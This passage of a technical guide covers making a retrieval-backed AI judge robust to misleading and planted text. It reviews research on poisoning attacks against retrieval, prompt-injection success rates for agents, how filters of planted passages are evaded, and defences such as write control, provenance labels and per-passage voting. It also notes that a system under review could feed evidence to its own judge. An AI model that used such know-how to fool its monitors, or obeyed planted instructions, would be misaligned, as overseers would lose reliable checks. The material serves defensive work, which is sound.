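These controlled tests had one relevant passage in a known position. In ordinary use, nobody knows which of the top results is relevant and which is misleading. The researchers gave four models the top five search results in five different orders. Two of the orders used the controlled results to favour relevant passages or to weaken distracting ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

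| Order | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best result first | 68.5 | 65.8 | 69.1 | 74.3 |
| Best result last, next to the question | 71.3 | 68.0 | 69.6 | 74.4 |
| Random | 71.0 | 66.7 | 69.9 | 74.6 |
| Arranged to favour relevant passages | 71.7 | 67.3 | 69.6 | 74.3 |
| Arranged to weaken distracting passages | 70.8 | 66.2 | 69.3 | 75.5 |

None of the arrangements was significantly better than a random order, probably because relevant and distracting passages both rank near the top, so an arrangement that favours one also favours the other. All the questions had short factual answers, and the researchers left fact-checking for later work.

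Lee and colleagues also varied the position of the question in NoisyBench, and recommend putting it after all the retrieved material. The largest drop occurred when a random chat log came after the question, probably because the model answered the chat instead. The evidence is less clear for random documents and hard negatives, which also lowered performance when they came before the question. Putting the question last is still a sensible default because it takes no extra work.

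### Numbered sentences and citations

Kumar and colleagues had more success when they numbered the sentences in the source and told the judge to cite one for each error it reported. False alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of marked errors the judge found fell by only half a percentage point. The method adds a few tokens per sentence and per reported error.

The researchers aimed to cut false alarms by 25% but achieved a 14% reduction. There were only 33 error-free answers, so that amounts to about 16 fewer complaints in a single run. The result is promising, but the builder should repeat the test on local cases.

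A citation also makes a verdict easier to check. If the refund judge cites clause 14, a program can confirm that clause 14 applies to Ireland and was in force on the purchase date. A judge misled by the Canadian clause may still cite it, but the program will detect the mistake.

Other ways of reworking the source backfired. When the judge had to restate the source before giving its verdict, its balanced accuracy on summaries of long documents fell from 0.700 to 0.665. The restatements were mostly faithful, so errors in them don't seem to be the main cause. On short factual questions, restating made almost no difference. In another test, a separate program mapped the links between the answer's claims and the source, and the judge received this map as text. The judge found 97.9% of the marked errors, but its false alarms rose to 18.39 per error-free answer.

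Du and colleagues got better results by having their model copy out the evidence, but the model then worked from a fresh prompt containing only that copy. A judge that restates a whole document still has to find the relevant part.

### Changing the instructions

The simplest instruction is to ignore the retrieved text. She et al. warned the guardrails that the user's message might contain retrieved documents and told them to classify only the actual request or response. This slightly lowered the flip rate for three of the five guardrails on queries and for all five on responses.

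On queries, the instruction also raised the share of flips that were negative for four of the five guardrails. A guardrail can therefore flip less often and still have a larger net loss of catches. Suppose the instruction lowers a guardrail's flip rate on harmful queries from 10% to 9% but raises the negative share from 70% to 80%. The net loss, given by the earlier formula $f(2n-1)$, grows from 4.0 to 5.4 percentage points.

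This instruction suits only an overseer that doesn't need the documents. The refund judge has to use one passage and ignore the others, so its prompt should include a rule for choosing the right one, such as "Apply only the clause for the customer's country that was in force on the purchase date."

There is some evidence that telling a judge what types of requirement an answer must meet reduces false alarms. When Kumar and colleagues did this in tests on 166 answers written from retrieved passages, the judge raised 3.59 fewer false alarms per error-free answer, on average across different inputs. The researchers chose this way of dividing up the effects after their planned analysis had failed, so the figure needs confirmation. On a different task, their general list of error types increased false alarms.

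Lee and colleagues tried a prompt designed to help models find and use evidence in a large collection of documents. The prompt raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's simple average across the eleven tests by 6.4 points with hard negatives but lowered it by 3.2 points with random chat logs. It changed the averages of two Qwen3 models by about 1 point or less in both conditions.

They also tested three methods that automatically improve a prompt or build a set of notes for the model. None noticeably improved robustness. The methods removed only part of the noise and sometimes discarded information the model needed. They also rely on language models, which the same irrelevant text can mislead.

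### More reasoning for guardrails

She and colleagues also raised the reasoning effort of GPT-oss-120B from low to high. Its flip rate fell by about 0.5 percentage points on queries and 1.5 on responses. A smaller share of the query flips were negative, but most still were, so the guardrail still missed more harmful queries with the passages than without them.

GPT-oss-20B often used up its token limit while reasoning and failed to give a verdict in about 20% of cases. Builders who raise the effort setting therefore have to decide what happens when there is no verdict. For a guardrail that checks every message, the extra delay and expense may also outweigh such a small gain.

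### Fine-tuning on distracting passages

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on chosen examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples include the desired output, which the model learns to reproduce. To teach a model to resist distraction, the builder needs questions paired with misleading passages.

Amiraz and colleagues collected such passages from ordinary searches, from a language model that wrote the four kinds described earlier, and from a search designed to avoid the answer. The last method changes the query's vector. If $E_Q(q)$ is the vector for the question and $E_D(a)$ is the vector for its correct answer, the search uses:

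$$E(q,a) = E_Q(q) - \lambda E_D(a)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search avoids the answer, and 1 worked best. For the refund judge, subtracting the vector for "14 days in Ireland" would favour refund passages that lack the right rule.

In the best result, models fine-tuned on these passages answered 7.5% more accurately than models fine-tuned on ordinary retrieval results. Because both groups were fine-tuned, the comparison measures the benefit of choosing harder passages, not the benefit of fine-tuning as a whole.

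### Why supervised fine-tuning failed in NoisyBench

Lee and colleagues built a training set called NoisyInstruct from an existing collection of questions in mathematics, programming, science, conversation and other areas. They added two kinds of text:

- A hint gives background that helps with the question but doesn't state the answer.
- A distractor is one of the three kinds of irrelevant text used in NoisyBench.

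Each question appeared alone, with the hint, with the distractor, or with both. During supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to output both the answer and the helpful reference text.

This made two of the three models much worse, as the table below shows. The researchers blame catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages abilities a model already had, including some of its resistance to noise. This is plausible, since the models already reasoned well before they were retrained, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results.

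Short training examples are another possible cause. The researchers cut them off at 8,192 tokens, while most distractors in the benchmark are longer than 12,000. But a second training method, reinforcement learning, worked better even though the researchers limited its prompts to 4,096 tokens, so length alone can't explain the failure.

The contrast with Amiraz and colleagues may arise because they trained and tested on factual questions, whereas NoisyBench covers a much wider range of tasks. A refund judge has a narrow task, so supervised fine-tuning might still work for it. The builder would need to check that the judge hadn't lost other abilities, such as counting days.

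### Rewarding the model for finding the right evidence

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Lee and colleagues used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several answers to the same prompt and makes those whose rewards are above the group's average more likely.

They tried two rewards. The first depended on whether the final answer was correct. The second added a reward for finding the helpful text, which the model had to copy or paraphrase into a marked-off part of its reasoning. Another language model compared this part with the hint and gave a reward of 1 or 0.

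The refund judge shows why the second reward can help. Suppose it flags the wrongful refund in all three attempts, but only one attempt relies on the current Irish clause. The other two rely on the exchange clause, which also says 14 days. If only the verdict is rewarded, each attempt gets 1 point, and the model learns nothing from comparing them. Adding a point for relying on the right clause makes the rewards 2, 1 and 1, so training favours the attempt with the right reason.

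The table gives ordinary averages of the published scores with hard negatives:

| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward for the answer | Reward for the answer and the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.4 | 25.2 | 40.8 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.8 | 34.7 | 39.7 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50.3 | 33.7 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

Rewarding evidence as well as answers raised scores by about 2 to 3 points over rewarding answers alone. During training, it also reduced the share of answers in which a distractor had misled the reasoning. Scores on clean inputs improved too.

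The strongest model gained the least, 2.4 points in total. All three are well behind current models, so a builder with a capable judge shouldn't expect the larger gains. Some of the paper's percentages are also unreliable. It reports a 55% improvement for Qwen3-4B with random documents, but the published scores give about 25%. The starting scores of the Qwen models also differ from those in the benchmark's main results, so only comparisons within a row are safe.

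### Training against stray instructions

Su and colleagues used GRPO to teach Qwen3-8B to ignore text that looks like an instruction. They generated 2,000 training examples in the same form as DistractionIF's. The reward was the share of the five criteria a response met, so a response that did the task in the right format but obeyed one stray instruction received 0.8. An all-or-nothing reward would have given that response zero, the same as a complete failure.

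The table gives the percentage of responses that met all five criteria:

| Where the task appeared | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| In the same message as the text | 54.0 | 66.0 |
| In a later message | 63.4 | 66.3 |
| In the system prompt | 60.0 | 75.5 |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 15.5%" is the last row's gain in percentage points. All the training examples had the task and text in one message, so the model had learned something that carried over to other layouts. Its scores on two general tests of instruction-following rose slightly.

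The same process generated the training and test examples, with the same kinds of stray instruction, so the gain may be smaller on real documents. The tasks were also text jobs such as translation and extraction, so it isn't known whether the training would stop a judge from obeying an instruction such as "Approve all refund requests during the January sale."

### Training a judge

A builder could combine these ideas by rewarding the refund judge for reaching the right verdict and citing the right clause. The training cases should include clean twins, because a judge rewarded only for catches would learn to flag everything. They should also vary the number of days allowed in each country. Otherwise, the judge may memorise "14 days for Ireland" and keep applying it after the policy changes.

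Training against irrelevant text requires a model whose weights the builder can change, cases with the right clause marked, and a lot of computing power. Lee and colleagues used 16 data-centre GPUs to train models with 30 billion parameters or fewer. Citations, a country filter and a clearer instruction require much less, so it makes sense to test those first.

| Remedy | Evidence | Cost | Tested on |
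|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance grader | Better answers on four question sets (Yan and colleagues) | One small model call per passage, and the risk of dropping the right one | Question answering, including true-or-false questions |
| Reordering passages | No significant gain over random order (Cuconasu and colleagues) | Almost none | Question answering |
| Numbered sentences and citations | False alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer (Kumar and colleagues) | Slightly longer input and output | A judge |
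| Restating the source | Balanced accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665 on summaries (Kumar and colleagues) | Longer output | A judge |
| Instruction to ignore retrieved text | Slightly fewer flips in 8 of 10 tests, but often a larger share of negative ones (She and colleagues) | Almost none | Guardrails |
| High reasoning effort | Flip rate fell by 0.5 to 1.5 points (She and colleagues) | More delay and expense, and sometimes no verdict | Guardrails |
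| Supervised fine-tuning | Up to 7.5% better with harder passages (Amiraz and colleagues); two of three models got worse (Lee and colleagues) | Training data and computing power | Question answering; mixed tasks |
| Reward for the answer and the evidence | Gains of 2.4 to 15.7 points with hard negatives (Lee and colleagues) | Marked evidence and more computing power | Mixed tasks, not judging |
| Reward for ignoring stray instructions | Gains of 2.9 to 15.5 points (Su and colleagues) | 2,000 examples with criteria, and computing power | Text tasks, not judging |

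## Limiting the damage from planted text

Someone plants text to get a particular verdict from the judge, whereas the misleading clauses in the refund case reach it by accident, because they resemble the query. Tests on ordinary search results are therefore a poor guide to how much harm planted text can do.

### What changes when someone chooses the text

Suppose one refund search in 500 returns a passage that makes the judge pass a wrongful refund. An ordinary test would show that about 0.2% of verdicts are wrong, which the shop might accept. But if someone adds a passage like this that most refund searches return, most verdicts could be wrong.

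Let $H(p)$ be the probability that passage $p$ causes a wrong verdict. With one retrieved passage per case, an ordinary test measures an average, while an adversary can aim for the maximum:

$$\text{average harm} = \sum_p w_p H(p) \qquad \text{worst-case harm} = \max_{p \in A} H(p)$$

Here $w_p$ is the share of searches that return $p$, and $A$ is the set of passages the adversary can add. The maximum can be high even when the average is low. The builder can lower the maximum by restricting who can write to the collection, which shrinks $A$, or by ensuring that no single passage can decide a verdict.

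The adversary might be an outside seller who can edit a help page, a customer whose messages end up in the case file, or the system under review. Many assistants write case notes, summaries or memories, and if the judge's search covers these, the assistant supplies evidence about its own conduct. Even without bad intent, an assistant that misreads a clause and records the mistake in its notes gives the judge a second source for it.

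### False evidence and planted instructions

Planted text can be false evidence, such as an invented refund clause, or an instruction aimed at the judge. Such an instruction resembles the stray handbook line about January sales, except that someone put it there on purpose.

Planted instructions and invented clauses need different defences. Telling the judge to treat retrieved text as evidence, not instructions, may stop a planted instruction, but it does nothing against an invented clause, because the judge is supposed to use clauses as evidence. Checking the cited clause against the shop's register exposes an invented clause but may not expose a planted instruction, because a judge that follows one can still cite a real clause.

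### How much harm researchers have measured

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks on 15 question sets. In the main set-up, GPT-4o-mini read the top five retrieved passages. On Natural Questions, the seven attacks that aimed at a specific wrong answer succeeded on 51% to 97% of the targeted questions.

The researchers then added more passages with correct answers to the collection. One attack's success rate fell from 97% to 14% after a medium-sized addition and to 10% after a large one. The most persistent attack's rate fell from 88% to 50% and then to 20%. In the original collection, most searches had found only one correct passage. The refund judge likewise has only one correct clause to rely on. *Toward Robust RALMs* (Park and Lee, 2024) similarly found that models were more vulnerable to an adversarial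 document when the other retrieved documents lacked the answer.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues also tested agents that look up past solutions in a memory and found them highly vulnerable to planted entries. A monitor that looks up past cases works in much the same way.

GPT-4o-mini is far behind current models. Developers' system cards give newer figures for planted instructions, although for agents rather than judges. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some scenarios were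 probably much more resistant than others. Even so, a single-attempt figure understates the risk if the adversary can keep trying.

Later Claude models did better. With safeguards on, attacks on Opus 4.8's browser agent succeeded 0.5% of the time, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder reports no successes against Opus 5's browser agents in 129 scenarios, and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan. But OpenAI's score for resisting known attacks through connected services fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when the attack came directly through chat and higher ones when it came through tools and external content. The higher rates are the relevant ones for a judge, because retrieved text is external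 content.

These scores measure whether a model obeys planted instructions. A model that never does so may still believe a false clause.

### Why a filter's score can mislead

One defense is to filter out planted passages before the judge sees them. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) found that near-perfect results for such filters often depended on how researchers had built the test passages. When Kumar and Sahaym removed one telltale feature from a published set of planted passages, a leading filter missed 76% of them, up from 19%. The search still returned 93% of the edited passages.

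They also looked at AUROC, a common score for filters, which is the chance that a filter rates a random planted passage as more suspicious than a random honest one. After a superficial change to the planted passages, their own experimental filter still had an AUROC of 0.953, but its miss rate at the chosen threshold rose from zero to 99%. Moving the threshold to allow 5% false alarms would have cut the misses to 32%. A builder therefore needs to know the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at the threshold the filter will use. Of the 21 published evaluations they surveyed, 12 gave no such false-alarm rate.

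Some filters did better. TrustRAG's released filter removed 98% of the planted passages even without the telltale feature, but it also removed 12% of the legitimate ones. If it removed the current Irish clause that often, the refund judge would lose its only good evidence in about one case in eight.

### Controlling who can write to the collection

Write control is the most direct defence because it works against both false evidence and instructions. The builder lists every person and program that can add or change text, then decides what each source may be used to prove. For the shop, the result might be:

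| Material | Who can write to it | What the judge may use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Register of refund clauses | Policy staff, with a second person's approval | The rule |
| Order and payment records | The payment system | Dates and amounts |
| Assistant's case notes | The assistant | Claims to check, never proof |
| Help pages | Staff and outside sellers | Nothing |

The judge should search only the first two. If it has to read the case notes, they should go in the prompt as part of the conduct under review, not as evidence. The system under review should not be able to write to anything that can settle its own verdict, even indirectly, such as through a nightly program that copies case notes into the policy collection.

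Keeping old versions and a log of changes also lets the shop restore the previous text if someone finds a false clause, and recheck every verdict that relied on that clause.

### Labelling where each passage came from

A provenance label records who supplied a passage and when. It lets the shop enforce the rules in the table:

1. When a document enters the collection, software records the account that supplied it.
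2. The software stores this label separately from the text, so that nothing written in the document can change it.
3. The search excludes unapproved sources before it ranks anything.
4. After the verdict, a program checks that the cited clause came from an approved source.

The label must come from the login system. Kumar and Sahaym assume that an adversary controls a document's text and any claims it contains about itself, so their filter ignores those claims, including headings such as "Official policy."

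A label shows who supplied a text but not whether it is true. If someone takes over a policy employee's account and adds a false clause, or the employee adds one by mistake, the clause gets a valid label. Kumar and Sahaym leave this case out of their threat model. In their experiments, the source labels perfectly separated planted passages from genuine ones, but they had assigned the sources themselves, so they don't count this as evidence that the labels detect planted text.

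### Separating data from instructions

The builder can keep retrieved passages in a marked-off region of the prompt, as *AdaGuard* does with the record it reviews, and tell the judge that everything there is material to assess. Software should also remove or encode any boundary markers inside a passage, which could otherwise make the region appear to end early.

The model still reads everything as one stream of tokens, so the boundary depends on its training. Even after Su and colleagues trained a model to ignore stray instructions, it failed between a quarter and a third of their tests, although nobody had designed those instructions as attacks.

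It therefore makes sense to limit what a planted instruction can do if the judge follows it. The refund judge doesn't need tools or the ability to send messages or change records. If it can output only a verdict and a clause number, a planted instruction can cause a wrong verdict but can't make the judge issue a refund.

### Judging each passage alone

When a judge reads ten passages in one prompt, a single planted passage can affect how it reads the other nine. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevent this with a method called RobustRAG. Adapted to a judge, it works like this:

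1. The judge reads the case with one passage and outputs PASS, FLAG or INSUFFICIENT.
2. It repeats this for every passage, each time in a fresh prompt.
3. An ordinary program discards the INSUFFICIENT outputs and counts the rest.

A planted passage can now change only its own vote, whether it contains false evidence or an instruction. Suppose ten passages produce 8 votes for FLAG and 2 for PASS, a margin of 6. Altering one passage can move one vote from FLAG to PASS, which narrows the margin by 2. If two votes move, FLAG still wins 6 to 4, but if three move, the vote is tied at 5 to 5.

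In general, $a$ altered passages can narrow a margin $M$ by at most $2a$, so the verdict is safe if:

$$2a < M$$

| Votes from ten passages | Margin | Altered passages the verdict survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 8 to 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 to 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 to 0, with 7 INSUFFICIENT | 3 | 1 |
| 1 to 0, with 9 INSUFFICIENT | 1 | 0 |

The same calculation works in reverse. If the shop sees a live vote of 8 to 2 and believes that at most two passages are planted, replacing those passages with their honest versions couldn't change the winner.

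Adding a new passage does no more damage than altering one, and sometimes less. The new passage pushes the lowest-ranked one out of the top ten. If the displaced passage was a vote for FLAG, the margin narrows by 2, but if it was a vote for PASS, the margin stays the same.

The guarantee assumes that an honest passage always produces the same vote. Xiang and colleagues ensured this by having the model always choose its most probable next token. If a judge samples its reasoning at random, an honest passage's vote can change between runs, so the builder should allow for losing some extra votes.

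The closest test to a judge with fixed verdicts used 100 multiple-choice questions and ten passages from Google Search. Llama-2-7B answered 79% correctly when it read all the passages together and 78% with voting. For 69% of the questions, voting guaranteed the correct answer whatever an adversary put in one added passage. The guarantee covered only 26% to 38% of questions with short written answers, because software has to combine differently worded answers by counting their keywords or adding up token probabilities. With Mistral-7B, voting on multiple-choice questions took about 1.6 times as long as reading everything at once, rather than ten times, because each prompt was much shorter.

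### When most passages say nothing useful

The guarantee depends on the number of useful passages, not the number retrieved. If nine out of ten are irrelevant to the case, one planted passage can cancel the vote of the only useful one, or take its place and reverse the verdict. Counting INSUFFICIENT as a vote wouldn't help, because it would usually win and the judge would rarely reach a verdict.

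This probably explains why RobustRAG did less well in the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues. On Natural Questions, attacks aimed at a specific wrong answer still succeeded 23% to 31% of the time. Most searches had only one correct passage to begin with, so RobustRAG had no majority of correct passages to rely on.

Voting can fail even without an adversary. In the refund case, the current Irish clause leads to FLAG, the memo to INSUFFICIENT, and the previous Irish clause and the Canadian clause may each lead to PASS. If both do, PASS, the wrong verdict, beats FLAG by 2 to 1. Voting suits questions that many independent sources answer, such as whether a public event took place. A company rule usually has one authoritative source, so the judge should look it up there.

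### Evidence spread over several passages

Suppose one passage says that Irish customers have 14 days, another says that faulty goods are exempt from the limit, and a third records that the headphones were faulty. Together they show that the refund on day 20 was correct. When the judge reads them separately, it outputs FLAG for the first and INSUFFICIENT for the other two, so the correct refund is flagged by 1 vote to 0.

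Xiang and colleagues' method can group passages before judging them, but this weakens the guarantee. Ten passages in groups of three make four groups, and a unanimous verdict holds if one group is altered but may not if two are. In groups of five, there are only two votes, so one altered group can undo the verdict. The related passages also have to be in the same group. The researchers leave questions that require combining several passages for later work, and suggest splitting them into simpler ones. For the refund, the judge could vote separately on the time limit, the exemption and the fault, and a program could combine the answers. Each of these votes would need its own majority from unaltered passages.

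### Later methods with guarantees

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has a model answer from each passage alone. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and software keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked passages. The answering model then reads these passages together, which helps with long answers. But the software discards passages that don't answer the question on their own, so it would still lose the exemption for faulty goods.

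One planted instruction in the top-ranked of ten passages cut GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on Natural Questions from 66.6% to 31.2%. With the new filtering method, accuracy fell from 66.0% to 59.6%. When the contradiction checker is imperfect, the method's formal guarantee holds only if at most a fifth of the passages are planted, the checker rarely errs, and there are many passages. In a harsher test, with five planted passages per question and room for ten passages in total, Kumar and Sahaym's version of the filter missed 94% of the planted passages and removed 46% of the genuine ones.

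The two groups disagree about whether rank is a sign of reliability. Shen and colleagues argue that decades of work on search engines have made it hard to push a bad page to the top. Xiang and colleagues don't rely on rank because adversaries can manipulate it. Both positions are reasonable for web search, but a company's internal search usually ranks by similarity alone, with no protection against manipulation, so the refund judge shouldn't treat a high rank as a reason to trust the text.

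Other methods combine or screen passages differently. *PRA-RAG* (2026) samples small sets of passages and combines the model's internal representations of them. Its default test has one planted passage among eight. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) puts the defence in the retriever, before the model reads anything. *RAGuard* (2026) reduced successful attacks on Natural Questions to zero, but it runs the answering model k + 1 times per question. The planted passages in its tests had almost no effect on keyword search even without a defence, so the result mainly concerns vector search.

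### How deep to search under attack

A deeper search can return more planted passages, but also more honest ones. With voting, going deeper helps when it adds more honest useful votes than planted ones. Suppose an adversary has managed to plant three passages, all of which rank near the top:

| k | Planted votes | Honest votes, many independent sources | Honest votes, one authoritative clause |
|---|---|---|---|
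| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 20 | 3 | 11 | 1 |

When the honest side has many independent sources, it loses at k = 5 but wins at k = 10, whereas with only one authoritative clause it loses at every depth. If the adversary can add unlimited passages, planted text may fill the extra places too, and then retrieving more passages doesn't help even with many honest sources.

The measurements are consistent with this. When Xiang and colleagues allowed one planted passage and raised k from 2 to 20, the guarantees improved, with smaller gains after 10. Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested a model that read all the passages together. They found that most attacks on the original Natural Questions collection worked well at every depth. In the collections with extra correct passages, a deeper search returned more planted text but usually didn't make attacks more successful, though two attacks became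 more effective with depth in the medium-sized collection.

Retrieving more passages is, by itself, weak protection against planted instructions when the model reads everything in one prompt. In Shen and colleagues' tests without a defence, one planted instruction in the top passage reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy to 31.2% with ten passages and 30.2% with fifty. For the refund judge, retrieving only a few passages from an approved collection is the better choice.

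### What has been tested on overseers

Xiang et al. and Shen et al. tested their methods on question answering and on writing biographies. The benchmark by Zhang, Xin et al. covers question answering and some agents, and the system-card figures come from agents. She et al. tested overseers, but with Wikipedia passages that weren't written to mislead them. *AdaGuard* builds an overseer that separates data from instructions, but this doesn't show how much the separation contributes. The logic of the voting guarantee applies to any judge with fixed verdicts, but the share of cases it would protect has to be measured again.

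The shop can measure this on a private copy of its collection. For each case, the builder replaces one, then two, then three honest passages with the existing clauses that most mislead the judge, and records when the verdict changes. A separate run should use harmless instructions, such as a request to add a certain word to the explanation, to test whether the judge follows instructions in retrieved text. The builder should report the worst result for each case as well as the average. The worst result is only a lower limit on the possible harm, because an adversary may find text that misleads the judge more than anything in the test.

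## Deciding what to do with a doubtful verdict

Even with a good search, the refund judge will sometimes lack the clause it needs, or have two clauses that disagree. The shop then has to decide what happens to the assistant's reply:

| Option | Refund example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | The judge outputs INSUFFICIENT | Too many cases without a verdict |
| Search again | Software repeats the search with the customer's country added | More misleading text |
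| Block | Software holds the payment | Customers wait for refunds they are owed |
| Send back for revision | The assistant rewrites its reply to meet the judge's complaint | A false complaint spoils a correct reply |
| Hand over | A member of staff decides | Cost, and the reviewer's own mistakes |

Abstaining only postpones the decision, because the shop still has to choose another option or let the reply through.

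### Defining sufficient evidence

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in the text. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory text is insufficient. If the text supports several answers, it is sufficient only if it shows which one applies.

In the refund case, the current Irish clause is sufficient, but the Canadian clause alone is not. The current and previous Irish clauses together are sufficient only if their dates show which was in force. The previous clause alone, if undated, also counts as sufficient even though it leads to the wrong verdict, because the definition only requires the text to support an answer, whether or not the text is right.

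The definition doesn't depend on knowing the correct answer, so a language model can apply it to live cases. The researchers prompted the model to break the question into steps, answer each step from the text, and then label the text. On 115 cases that people had labelled, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 93% of the time with one worked example in the prompt and 87% without one.

Some cases need more than one label. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) examines questions that the text covers only in part, where a model should answer some parts and abstain on others. The refund judge may likewise have the time limit but not the list of excluded items, so it should decide for each check whether to report INSUFFICIENT.

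### How often models answer anyway

In 52 of the 115 cases, the text was insufficient. The table shows the percentage of these cases in which each model answered wrongly, abstained or answered correctly, starting with the model that was wrong most often:

| Model | Wrong | Abstained | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37 | 54 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 35 | 56 | 10 |
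| GPT-4o | 15 | 62 | 23 |

On three larger question sets, the strongest models were right in 35% to 62% of the cases with insufficient text, mostly because they could answer without it. A rule to abstain whenever the text is insufficient would lose those correct answers. That loss matters less for a judge, because a judge choosing between two verdicts will often be right by luck, and nobody can check a verdict without evidence.

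These models date from 2024. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models, including recent ones such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, on 300 questions about features added to Minecraft after the date of the document collection. With five retrieved passages, the models correctly responded that they lacked the answer 56.4% of the time on average. Neither model size nor release date was significantly associated with this rate, although larger models were more accurate on questions whose answers were in the collection.

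Some recent models often denied that the new feature existed. When asked about copper horse armour, one replied that it wasn't a recognised item and so gave no protection. A refund judge that made the same mistake would conclude from a failed search that the shop has no Irish time limit, and would pass the reply.

How reliably a model abstains also depends on what is wrong with the text. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, told three small models to abstain if the text lacked the information they needed. They answered at most 3% of questions when the answer was missing, but 41.6% when one passage had been edited to support a wrong answer. In 63% of those answers, they repeated the wrong name or number from the edited passage. Comparing each answer with the model's own memory cut the 41.6% answer rate to 13.3%, but also discarded many correct answers.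 A shop's policy isn't in the model's memory, so the refund judge's verdicts need to be compared with the register of clauses instead.

Text that is nearly specific enough causes a milder version of the problem. In *CLADE* (2026), giving three small models a page with no information about the answer raised their abstention rate by 28.5 percentage points compared with giving them no page. A page that gave only the answer's general category raised it by 14.7 points.

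### Combining sufficiency with confidence

Joren and colleagues improved abstention by combining the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its answer. They measured confidence by asking the model to rate its own answers. A logistic regression, fitted to past cases, then predicts the chance that an answer is wrong. With $s = 1$ for sufficient text and 0 otherwise, and $r$ for the self-rated chance of being right, it has the form:

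$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bs + cr)}}$$

Suppose fitting this to the refund judge's past verdicts gives $a = 3$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = -4$, and the shop withholds any verdict with a predicted error above 0.30:

| Evidence | Confidence | Predicted chance of error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 0.90 | 0.11 | Keep |
| Sufficient | 0.60 | 0.29 | Keep |
| Insufficient | 0.99 | 0.28 | Keep |
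| Insufficient | 0.90 | 0.35 | Withhold |

Changing the 0.30 limit gives either more verdicts or more accurate ones. The combined method raised the accuracy of the answers that models gave by 2 to 10% compared with using confidence alone. The gains were largest on HotpotQA, whose questions often need several facts. Adding the label didn't help Gemma on a harder set of questions.

Training a model to abstain worked less well. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples that included "I don't know" as the answer when the text was insufficient. On the harder set, its share of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

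Later results suggest judging sufficiency is still difficult. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) tested Joren and colleagues' prompt with GPT-6 Luna on pairs of cases, one with sufficient text and the other with a close but insufficient match. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.784, where 0.5 is chance, and the paper's own small scoring model scored 0.837. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier 93% because the task and cases differed.

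They also used their scorer to decide whether to call each of 12 small models. The models then answered fewer of the cases with insufficient text (51.1%, down from 63.6%), but also fewer of the cases with sufficient text (78.3%, down from 86.1%). If 100 of 1,000 cases had insufficient text, this would prevent about 12 unsupported answers and lose about 70 supported ones. A sufficiency check is therefore useful mainly when searches fail often or unsupported verdicts are very harmful.

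### Searching again

If the evidence is insufficient, the obvious response is to search for more. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* describes a commercial system that keeps searching until it has sufficient context. Repeated searching suits questions that need a chain of lookups, such as finding a server's ID in one database and then its specifications in another.

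But more searching can also lead a model to answer when it should have abstained. Thakur and colleagues let models request up to two more searches when they judged the first results insufficient. Correct abstentions fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%. GPT-oss-120B first abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then searched again and answered using a passage about Magma Cubes. The researchers couldn't separate the effect of the extra text from that of the prompt asking whether the text was sufficient.

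In the refund case, a lookup by country and date is a better second attempt than another similarity search. If the lookup also fails, the clause is probably missing from the register, and the case should go to a person.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose the shop checks 10,000 replies, of which 100 are bad, and a person reviews every reply that the judge flags. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the judge flags 495 of the 9,900 good replies. At 8%, it flags 792. The 297 additional needless reviews take about 25 hours at five minutes each.

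If the judge catches 90 of the bad replies in both cases, the share of correct flags falls from 15% to 10%. Even if the change that raised the false-alarm rate also let the judge catch the other ten bad replies, the shop would pay for about 30 needless reviews per extra catch. At €3 per review, that is about €89, more than the €60 average refund used earlier.

If the shop blocks flagged replies automatically, those 297 false alarms affect customers instead of staff. Blocking makes the most sense when an action is hard to undo and a delay does little harm. Holding a payment until the next working day meets both conditions, but refusing the refund outright doesn't.

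### Sending the output back for revision

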